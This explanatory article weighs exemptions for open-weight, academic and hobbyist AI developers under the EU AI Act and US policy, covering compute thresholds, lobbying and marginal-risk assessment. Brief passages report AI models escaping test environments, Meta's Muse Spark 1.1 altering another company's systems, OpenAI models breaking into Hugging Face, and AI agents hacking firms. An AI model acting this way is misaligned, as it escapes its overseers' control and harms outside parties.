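# Should open-source, academic and hobbyist AI developers be exempt from frontier AI obligations?

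## Frontier obligations and the EU's open-source exemption

Frontier obligations are legal duties on the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They typically require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities, follow a written safety plan, document how they built the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to a regulator. The European Union imposes such duties through its AI Act, in force since August 2024, and California and New York have passed narrower laws. The usual target is a large company that sells access to a model running on its own servers. But some companies give powerful models away, universities train models for research, and hobbyists modify models at home. Since 2023 legislators have argued over whether the law should exempt any of these developers.

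A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it does. During training, a computer compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or fragment of a word) with the actual one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and change it. Many commercial developers keep their weights private and answer customers' requests over the internet, which lets them watch for misuse and cut users off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. People who download a model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change its behaviour, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. The result is a derivative model, whose maker may have no connection with the original developer.

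Most legislators distinguish frontier models from ordinary ones by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Developers can estimate this figure before training starts, but it tracks capability only roughly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe it as "an imperfect proxy".

A law can exempt developers based on licence, size or purpose. An exemption by licence covers developers who let everyone use, study, modify and share the model. An exemption by size, measured by the developer's revenue or the model's training compute, covers nearly every hobbyist and most academics, whatever licence they use. An exemption by purpose is usually for scientific research, so it covers a university laboratory and possibly a corporate one. Only an exemption by licence can help a well-funded company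 that publishes the weights of a very large model, so the argument over "open source" is mostly about companies of that kind.

### What the AI Act waives

The EU has gone furthest in basing exemptions on a model's licence. Its AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that can do many tasks and that others can build into many products. As a working test, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Whoever develops such a model and puts it on the EU market under their own name is its "provider".

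*Article 53*, as the European Commission publishes it, gives every provider four tasks:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, ready for regulators who ask for it;
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their own products;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Article 54 also requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties under Article 53(2) and from appointing a representative under Article 54(6). The copyright policy and the public summary remain mandatory. The European Commission's explanation is that published weights, with information on the model's architecture and use, already give outsiders much of what the documentation would, but need not reveal anything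 about the training data or how the developer respected copyright.

The waiver is modest because, to qualify for it, a developer must still publish the model's capabilities, its limitations and the technical means of integrating it. The developer mainly avoids preparing the formal file on training and testing and paying for a representative.

The exemption does not cover models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for risks of large-scale harm that come with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and meet the duties that the exemption would otherwise waive. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties apply even to openly licensed models because, although openness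 can replace paperwork about a model, publishing the weights does not test whether the model can help someone build a weapon. A provider may try to show that its model is less capable than expected from its training compute. It may not argue that its safeguards have removed the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of complying with the duties, not as grounds for avoiding them.

A separate clause exempts open-source AI systems (finished applications built on models) from the Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its labelling and disclosure rules. The law firm Orrick, in *The EU AI Act* (2024), describes this exemption as surprisingly limited.

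The Act has a separate exclusion for research. Recital 25 excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and it also excludes research on any model until that model is placed on the market. Placing a model on the market includes supplying it for free in the course of a commercial activity, and the Commission gives a first upload to a public repository as an example. A university group that posts its weights online, as good scientific practice encourages, may therefore have to work out whether the research exclusion still covers it. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act's duties apply to many more research projects than researchers realise.

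Recital 25 does not distinguish between universities and companies, so a large commercial developer can also invoke it for testing before release. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was investigating two such developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, after their AI agents hacked other firms, and that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied.

### Licences, money and modified models

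The guidelines of July 2025 set out what counts as a "free and open-source licence". They do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. To qualify for the exemption, a licence must let everyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, requires a separate commercial licence for certain uses, or requires extra permission once a product has more than a set number of users. The developer may still require credit and require derivatives to carry the same terms. It may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and does not single out particular users.

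Charging money for the model also ends the exemption, and the European Commission interprets "charging" broadly. It includes offering the model free for academic use but charging for commercial use, requiring users to buy support, and hosting the model only on a site that charges for access or shows advertisements. Collecting users' personal data also counts, unless the data serve only the model's security. A company can still sell optional support, or a premium version with advanced features, without losing the exemption for the free model. This allows the common business model of using free weights to attract customers to a paid service.

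The Commission considers someone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model to be a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification and the data used for it, unless the original was a systemic-risk model, in which case all the systemic-risk duties apply. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the compute threshold at present.

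These duties have applied since August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until 2 August 2026, when the Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €15 million for any provider with a turnover below €500 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties. An open-source provider whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP now faces enforcement of its copyright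 and training-summary duties. Providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### How the exemption came about

The Commission's original proposal covered only high-risk uses of AI and did not regulate models. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a text with duties for all "foundation models" (called general-purpose models in the final Act). That text exempted open-source components in general but expressly excluded foundation models from the exemption.

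Six organisations responded that July with *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023). They were Hugging Face and GitHub, which host models and code; EleutherAI and LAION, non-profit groups that build open models and datasets; and the advocacy organisations Creative Commons and Open Future. They objected on practical grounds that a volunteer project has no staff to run a quality management system, and that it often trains on borrowed computers, so it cannot measure their energy use. They also said that nobody in a loose collaboration can promise to keep documents for ten years. EleutherAI had worked for nearly three years without being a legal entity.

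They proposed a system of tiers. Every foundation model on the market would carry baseline duties of transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment, with heavier duties for models in commercial deployment or above some threshold. They did not seek an exemption from documentation, which they thought any successful open project needs anyway. They also asked legislators to declare that posting components in a public repository does not put them on the market, but the Commission's later guidelines took the opposite position for general-purpose models.

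In the autumn the pressure came instead from Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in April 2023 that had begun to publish open-weight models. Willison (2023) reproduced remarks in which its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared a model to an engine or a programming language and argued that society bans malware but does not regulate the language in which people write it. Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, ran Mistral's lobbying and warned that the Act could kill the company, as VentureBeat's *The EU AI Act passed but Mistral parties on* recalled. In November, France and Germany asked for the rules on foundation models to be dropped, and Parliament's negotiators reportedly ended a meeting early. Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) then revealed a joint paper in which the three governments proposed "mandatory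 self-regulation through codes of conduct".

The December compromise kept binding duties but exempted open-source models from most of them unless they posed systemic risk. It is hard to determine how much Mistral influenced this outcome. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) credits Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha with a decisive influence, and documents their unusual access to ministers. The French think tank IRIS, in *Mistral AI in Microsoft’s Orbit*, judged that the concessions to Paris and Berlin mainly concerned open source. The timing is consistent with these accounts, but Reuters reported that the governments had demanded self-regulation for all foundation models, open or closed, which they did not get. The open-source clause looks more like a concession made to reach a compromise than Mistral's original goal. Mensch called the final law "perfectly manageable".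 In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed those who had defended the company as a European alternative to American firms.

Open Future, a member of the July coalition, criticised the result. Its paper *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) argued that the tiers alone would have given open developers enough leeway, and that by adding a waiver, legislators had let open models be less transparent and less well documented than closed ones. This gave companies a reason to adopt an open licence just to avoid the paperwork.

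### Who counts as open source

Critics use the term "open-washing" for claiming the name and benefits of open source while withholding what makes a model open. The charge depends on what counts as open-source AI, and there is no agreed definition. Ordinary software is open source if its source code is available under a free licence. A model's weights are a poor equivalent of source code, because nobody can tell from them how the developer made the model or what data it was trained on.

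The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must release the weights, the training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may keep the data private, which some free-software advocates rejected as too generous.

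Meta's Llama models are the best-known disputed case. Meta has called them open source, and anyone who accepts the terms can download the weights. But the Llama 3.1 licence requires companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released to seek separate permission from Meta. It also forbids certain uses, and Meta has not published the training data. The Open Source Initiative does not accept Llama as open source. The Commission's guidelines name no company, but they rule out user-number thresholds like this one, so a Llama model under these terms would miss the exemption even if it were small.

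The EU's test is looser than the Open Source Initiative's in other respects. It does not require training code, requires only a summary of the data, and allows proportionate safety restrictions on use. More than 1,200 researchers collaborated on BLOOM, a multilingual model released under a "responsible AI" licence that bars certain harmful uses. Such a licence fails the Open Source Initiative's requirement that use be allowed for any purpose, but it could satisfy the Commission. A stricter EU test would make open-washing harder but would exclude some non-commercial projects that publish nearly everything.

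### Where the compute lines fall

A short calculation shows which developers these rules touch. For standard language models the Commission accepts the approximation

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where the parameters are, in effect, the weights. The factor of six comes from the way training works. For each token, each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the computer works out how to adjust it.

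The table compares the training compute of three examples with the two EU thresholds and with 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. The examples are a university model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens; Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens; and an 8-billion-parameter model that a hobbyist fine-tunes on 100 million tokens.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | 10^23 (EU: general-purpose) | 10^25 (EU: systemic risk) | 10^26 (California, New York) |
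|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's fine-tune | 4.8 × 10^18 | far below | far below | far below |
| University model | 8.4 × 10^22 | just below | about 120 times below | about 1,200 times below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | above | 3.8 times above | 2.6 times below |

The university model falls just below the threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Training it on 2.4 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion would put it over, and the Commission allows a 30% error in such estimates, which is wider than the gap. The threshold was set partly with academics in mind. The Commission raised the figure in its consultation draft after deciding that the Act should not cover the smaller models on which that figure was based, which universities and non-profit groups had trained purely for research. On the Commission's assumptions about hardware, the whole training run would take 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a month.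 Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 120 times as much computation. The licence exemption therefore matters for models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, because smaller models normally have no obligations to waive and larger ones do not qualify for the exemption.

The EU presumes that Llama 3.1 405B is a systemic-risk model, subject to the full set of duties, although Meta has until August 2027 to meet them because it released the model in July 2024. However, the model is not a frontier model under a 10^26 threshold.

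The threshold that matters for the hobbyist is a third of the original model's training compute. Fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a fine-tune crosses the threshold only if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original training did. For Llama 3.1 405B, that means more than 5.2 trillion tokens, about 50,000 times the hobbyist's 100 million. However, the indicator measures how much compute a change took, and a change that took little compute can still be important.

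Efficient design can also keep a powerful model below the systemic-risk threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released with open weights in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, although the model competed with the best closed models of its day. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities or reach, which would end the exemption, but until then the exemption applies.

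## Who wants an exemption and who opposes one

Some defenders of open models want the law to leave those models alone entirely, while others oppose only a ban or a licensing system and would accept safety tests. Their opponents rarely want to regulate hobbyists or universities. Most would apply the same capability test to open and closed models and exempt the weaker ones, so a well-funded company that publishes a very powerful model would have the same duties as its closed competitors.

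### Leaving open models alone

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, has made the broadest demand. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), its co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote that open source should face "no regulatory barriers". That would exempt every open model from all obligations, regardless of the model's capability or its developer's wealth. Andreessen feared that big AI companies would use talk of risk to win a government-protected cartel, and he saw open models as the remedy.

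In 2023 IBM asked governments to regulate risky uses of AI, to keep developers and users liable for harm, and not to license developers. Few duties would then attach to models, so someone who publishes weights would need no special exemption from frontier obligations. That December IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance, a group of more than 50 companies, universities and research bodies that promotes open development.

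Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness on 31 October 2023, the day before the first international AI safety summit opened in Britain. The signatories, who included Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, did not ask for an exemption from any particular duty. They admitted that people could abuse open models, but argued that people could abuse proprietary ones too, that public scrutiny makes technology safer, and that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. Hugging Face had not asked for an exemption from any particular duty either, and in the coalition paper of July 2023 it had accepted baseline duties for all foundation models.

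Meta had the most at stake, as the richest American company giving away large models. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source the path forward for AI and argued that wide access would make the technology safer. But under its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, Meta would withhold a model if it judged, from its own assessments, that the model could significantly help someone cause a catastrophe.

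Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". On 9 July 2026, Meta gave customers access to Muse Spark 1.1, whose weights it keeps private. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Meta also planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. An exemption based on a model's licence would then cover Muse Spark 1.2 but not the closely related 1.1.

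### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The White House and Congress began to consider proposals to ban or severely limit such models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, reported that the first 25 signatories did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla, IBM, Andreessen Horowitz, Mistral and EleutherAI.

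The signatories oppose a ban on open-weight models, arguing that defenders against AI-assisted cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace or reverse. They want government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They also defend distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying of closed models.

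The signatories do not ask in the letter to be excused from testing, documentation or incident reporting, so a company could sign it and support mandatory tests without contradicting itself.

The wording could cause a dispute later, because the signatories favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas a pre-release test looks for harms that nobody has yet suffered. A signatory who reads that phrase strictly could call such a test premature, especially if a company that failed it could not publish its weights.

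### One test for open and closed models

Safety researchers argued in 2023 that how a developer may release a model should depend on the model's risk. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, and other institutions accepted that open release had served most software well. They thought some future models might be too dangerous to publish, and that developers should assess this before deciding how to release a model.

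Early in 2025 Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* turned the idea into a proposal for legislators. Developers would assess each model against what was already available. They would restrict the riskiest models, such as one that could help design a biological weapon, to vetted researchers and keep the rest open to everyone. The proposal resembles Meta's framework but adds independent oversight, because a company has a conflict of interest when it assesses its own models.

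Among companies, Anthropic gave the fullest statement of this view, on 27 July 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing for safety, because people who want to build weapons are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for mandatory pre-release tests of all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and academia.

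Amodei agreed with the July signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He rejected their claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He thought the opposite was "at least as likely" and wanted tests to settle the matter.

The statement does not specify what should happen to a model that fails a test, and this matters more for open models than for closed ones. If a test finds that a model can give real help to someone making a pathogen, a closed developer can filter requests and still sell access. A developer who wants to publish the weights would need protections that survive modification. Amodei thinks there may be promising methods, but until they work, the same rule will burden open developers more. Supporters of the rule can answer that this is correct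 if open models really are more dangerous.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, says the government should ban dangerous models that fail testing. In August 2026 he argued that publishing a model's weights is a separate business decision, with no bearing on whether the model might misbehave in ordinary use. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during cybersecurity testing because of an outside tester's error and altered another company's systems. He wrote that it would make no sense for Muse Spark 1.2 to avoid the same scrutiny just because Meta plans to give it away. He added that Kimi K3 had also escaped from its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

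He also answers two practical objections. The first is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can remove a closed model's safeguards too, through fine-tuning or distillation. This reply is the weaker part of his case, because a closed developer offers fine-tuning on its own servers and can refuse or cut off a customer. A better reply would be to propose testing the open model with its safeguards already removed, since that is the version a hostile user would have.

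The other objection is that nobody can enforce a ban once copies have spread. MacCarthy responds that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud service, and both are subject to American law. A determined attacker abroad would still find a copy, so a ban would mainly reduce casual and commercial use. MacCarthy accepts that restricting use abroad requires international agreement, above all with China.

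### OpenAI, Google and the charge of protectionism

OpenAI's position has changed less than its conduct suggests. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed strict international oversight of the most powerful systems, while leaving companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold free of burdens such as licences and audits. In 2025 OpenAI published open-weight models. In July 2026 Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly.

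OpenAI did not sign the industry letter at first, but did so on the weekend of 25 July. The signatories oppose prohibition and premature restrictions, so OpenAI could sign it and still want tests. The company had not explained how open models would fit into its national framework. It wants lighter duties than Anthropic does, at least in Massachusetts, where Anthropic endorsed a version of a state bill that required independent tests every six months, public reports on the findings and civil penalties, and OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

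Google signed the letter the same weekend. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, keeps its main Gemini models closed but publishes the weights of a smaller family called Gemma, so Google has an interest on both sides. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he supported open source but had not heard a convincing answer to how to keep powerful open systems away from people who would misuse them. The letter contains no answer to that question, and signing it did not commit Google to a particular view on testing.

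That left Anthropic as the most prominent company outside the letter, and some of its critics said the reason was money. Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) quoted Bill Gurley of the venture firm Benchmark, who wrote that nearly everyone in the AI economy has a reason to prefer open models except Anthropic and OpenAI, "whose fortunes depend on keeping it closed". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape safety rules that their smaller competitors cannot meet. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, he was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business model.

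Amodei replied that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies, but that this had never been his goal and he opposed such a ban. His reply answers the crudest form of the accusation, but it is a weaker answer to Sacks's worry, which also covers mandatory tests. Tests will not hurt start-ups and universities if the law exempts them, but could still hold back a well-funded open competitor such as Meta or Reflection AI, an American company valued at $25 billion that had not released a model as of July.

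The other side has financial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, cloud companies rent out those chips, and venture firms own start-ups that would rather not pay for access to closed models. James noted that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Motive is therefore a poor guide to who is right, and the dispute has to be settled by asking whether the tests would catch real dangers at a bearable cost.

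### Washington changes its mind

In 2023 several American politicians treated open release as a danger in itself. After Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online that spring, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of abuse. They later proposed requiring developers of powerful models to obtain licences. President Biden's executive order that October required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and made no exception for open ones.

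Over the next two years, opinion shifted in favor of open models. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. J.D. Vance, then a Republican senator, recommended open source as the cure for political bias in big companies' models. The Biden administration's January 2025 export controls on model weights covered only closed models. Just Security links this to the backlash against SB 1047, a California safety bill that had included open ones. Hawley still favored restrictions and introduced a bill to ban all trade in AI models with China, including open models.

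The Trump administration went further in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, which contains more than 90 policy actions (Wilson Sonsini, *White House Releases America’s AI Action Plan*, 2025). The administration left the choice between open and closed release to developers. It wanted the government to create a supportive environment for open models and federal experts to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The plan included no exemption because there were no federal frontier obligations to be exempt from.

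Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the next policy shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with stronger cyber capabilities than any before it. Officials who had dismissed such risks began to arrange tests. In May, the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June, Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their most advanced models.

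Officials described Trump's AI framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and provides for a 30-day review before release. It excludes open models and explicitly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described the exemption as one for American companies' models. The exemption makes little practical difference to Chinese developers, since the scheme is voluntary and depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," which are models from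 Moonshot and Alibaba.

Lobbying may explain part of the exclusion. MacCarthy credits a campaign led by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before. Capability may also have played a part, since *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. The incident then in the news also involved closed models, two from OpenAI that had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. But a capability threshold would spare less capable open models anyway, so exempting the whole category makes a difference only once an open model catches up.

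The administration seems to have noticed this. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), citing people familiar with the meeting, reported that officials said at the same briefings that they might extend the framework to open models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing a WIRED report, described a plan to include open models once they reach frontier-level capabilities. That would bring the White House close to Anthropic's position, except that participation would still be voluntary.

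It is unclear whether the change has taken effect. The White House had still not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders must rely on accounts from people who have seen it. The secrecy hurts open developers in particular. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that officials had largely left them out of the preview. A company such as Reflection AI may therefore be exempt today without knowing what level of capability would end its exemption.

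The main bipartisan bill in Congress instead exempts developers by size. Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require transparency and independent assessments from a handful of companies, chosen by their spending on AI research and development, as co-sponsor Scott Franklin explained in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office. The bill would therefore cover Meta whether or not Meta published its models' weights.

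### Beijing's two commitments

China's government has encouraged open models more visibly than any other, and Chinese companies make many of the strongest ones. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks some observers were wrong to take this as a promise that releases would continue whatever the risk, because Xi's next point was the need to ensure "security and controllability" and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. China's rules on generative AI already commit the state to giving development and security equal emphasis.

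China's government has therefore not promised open developers an exemption like the EU's. It could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or otherwise, so Webster infers that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in the models released so far. The government also gains from the releases, which put Chinese technology into foreign companies' products, attract investors to Chinese start-ups and undercut American firms' prices. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the policy, since the state already watches the platforms where they would have to organise. He thinks a growing cyber threat to China's own interests is a more plausible reason for a clampdown.

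## Whether releasing weights adds risk

Whether publishing a model's weights makes anyone less safe depends on its marginal risk, meaning the risk that the release adds to what closed models, older open models and existing tools already allow. An open-weight model that can do something dangerous may add little risk, because people misuse closed models too and much of what a model could tell an attacker is already in textbooks or on the internet. If the marginal risk is small, the safety case against an exemption is weak, but if it is large, legislators have especially strong reason not to excuse open developers from testing.

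### A method in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security for estimating marginal risk. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but several worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. One of the threats they worked through was the automated search for security flaws in software:

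1. Name the threat, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is. Here the attacker uses a program to find flaws in other people's software, and may be a lone hacker, a small group or a state.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models. Attackers have long had automated tools for this, such as "fuzzers", which feed a program malformed input until it breaks. They also need only one flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them.
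3. List the existing defences. Defenders run the same tools on their own code, layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models make things worse. In early 2024 the authors knew of no attacker who had successfully used one in this way. They also doubted that closed models were much safer, because security staff search for flaws every day and a developer watching the requests cannot easily tell them from criminals.
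5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. Language models can extend the reach of fuzzers, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the assumptions. The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, would spend money on using them, and would not see the balance change dramatically as models improved.

On these grounds they judged the marginal risk low. Using the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. Open image models let non-experts make such images of a particular person, and users can easily get round the built-in restrictions. The models also run on an ordinary laptop, so nobody can stop them circulating.

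Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot show on its own that open models increase the danger. A lack of evidence means little when few people have looked, though defenders of open release have sometimes treated this finding as showing that open models add no danger. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, make the same point about the absence of any catastrophe so far.

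The method also has limits, which the paper acknowledges. It does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and it cannot deal with dangers that nobody has thought of. The paper sets aside scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control, calling them speculative. That was easier to justify in 2024 than after the summer of 2026, when several models got out of their test environments.

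### The NTIA inquiry

The American government took much the same approach. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also called for a study of open-weight models, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took on. In February 2024 NTIA asked the public what benefits and risks come from making model weights and other components widely available, and how the government should respond. Comments were due by 27 March, and NTIA received 332.

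NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) summarises commenters' arguments but does not count how many took each side. Commenters generally agreed that marginal risk was the right thing to measure. Supporters of restrictions argued that limits would stop malicious people from adapting powerful models and deny rival states a foundation to build on. Some opponents argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for software. NTIA itself listed other drawbacks of restriction, including slower safety research and investment moving abroad, and pointed out that American rules would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights.

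NTIA counted a risk from models with published weights as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, greater than the risk from other technologies and smaller models, and greater than the risk from open models already in circulation.

NTIA's stated purpose was to avoid rules for open models that were "unduly stricter" than those for comparable systems. That supports equal treatment, but an exemption needs a stronger argument. If an open model is exactly as dangerous as a closed one, its marginal risk over the closed model is zero, but that doesn't excuse its developer from testing for bioweapons risk if the closed model's developer has to. A better case for an exemption rests on the third condition, because overseeing a model that can do nothing its open predecessors couldn't is a poor use of a regulator's time.

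The officials concluded that the evidence justified neither restrictions at that time nor a promise never to impose them. They recommended a cycle of collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it.

To collect evidence, the government would encourage audits (and compel them if necessary), fund research, and keep a file on each risk with indicators and thresholds. Closed models would be especially useful evidence, because open models tend to reach the same abilities later. To evaluate the evidence, the government would measure that delay, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway", and develop better tests than a count of parameters. If a risk crossed a threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits, the government could restrict the weights or take other steps, such as controlling dangerous materials or improving email filters.

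In an appendix, NTIA used a grid to illustrate what might trigger restrictions. For a hypothetical weapon, officials would consider how much training a person needed to make it with a model's help, and how hard the materials were to buy. If the materials were lightly regulated or unregulated, restricting certain classes of model became an option once someone with a master's degree could make the weapon. If the materials were heavily regulated, it became an option only once a hobbyist or someone with a bachelor's degree could. It was never an option if only people with a specialised doctorate could make the weapon. NTIA offered the grid as a template and left real thresholds to specialists.

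NTIA admitted a weakness in the plan. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify holding back a model might appear only after its release. The government also lacked the staff to monitor the risks. In January 2025, six months after the report, President Trump rescinded the order that had prompted the inquiry.

### What later evidence adds

The advice to wait made most sense if open models stayed well behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, thought rising costs and secrecy might widen the gap. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek instead narrowed it in early 2025, though Meta's Llama 4 disappointed. Kimi K3 narrowed it again in July 2026 but did not close it.

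A short delay between closed and open models limits the risk that any one open release can add, since a closed model with similar abilities is already on sale. But the closed model's seller can monitor users and cancel their accounts, and an open copy comes without these safeguards. A short delay also leaves less time to prepare, and five months' warning is too short for a legislature that takes two years to pass a law.

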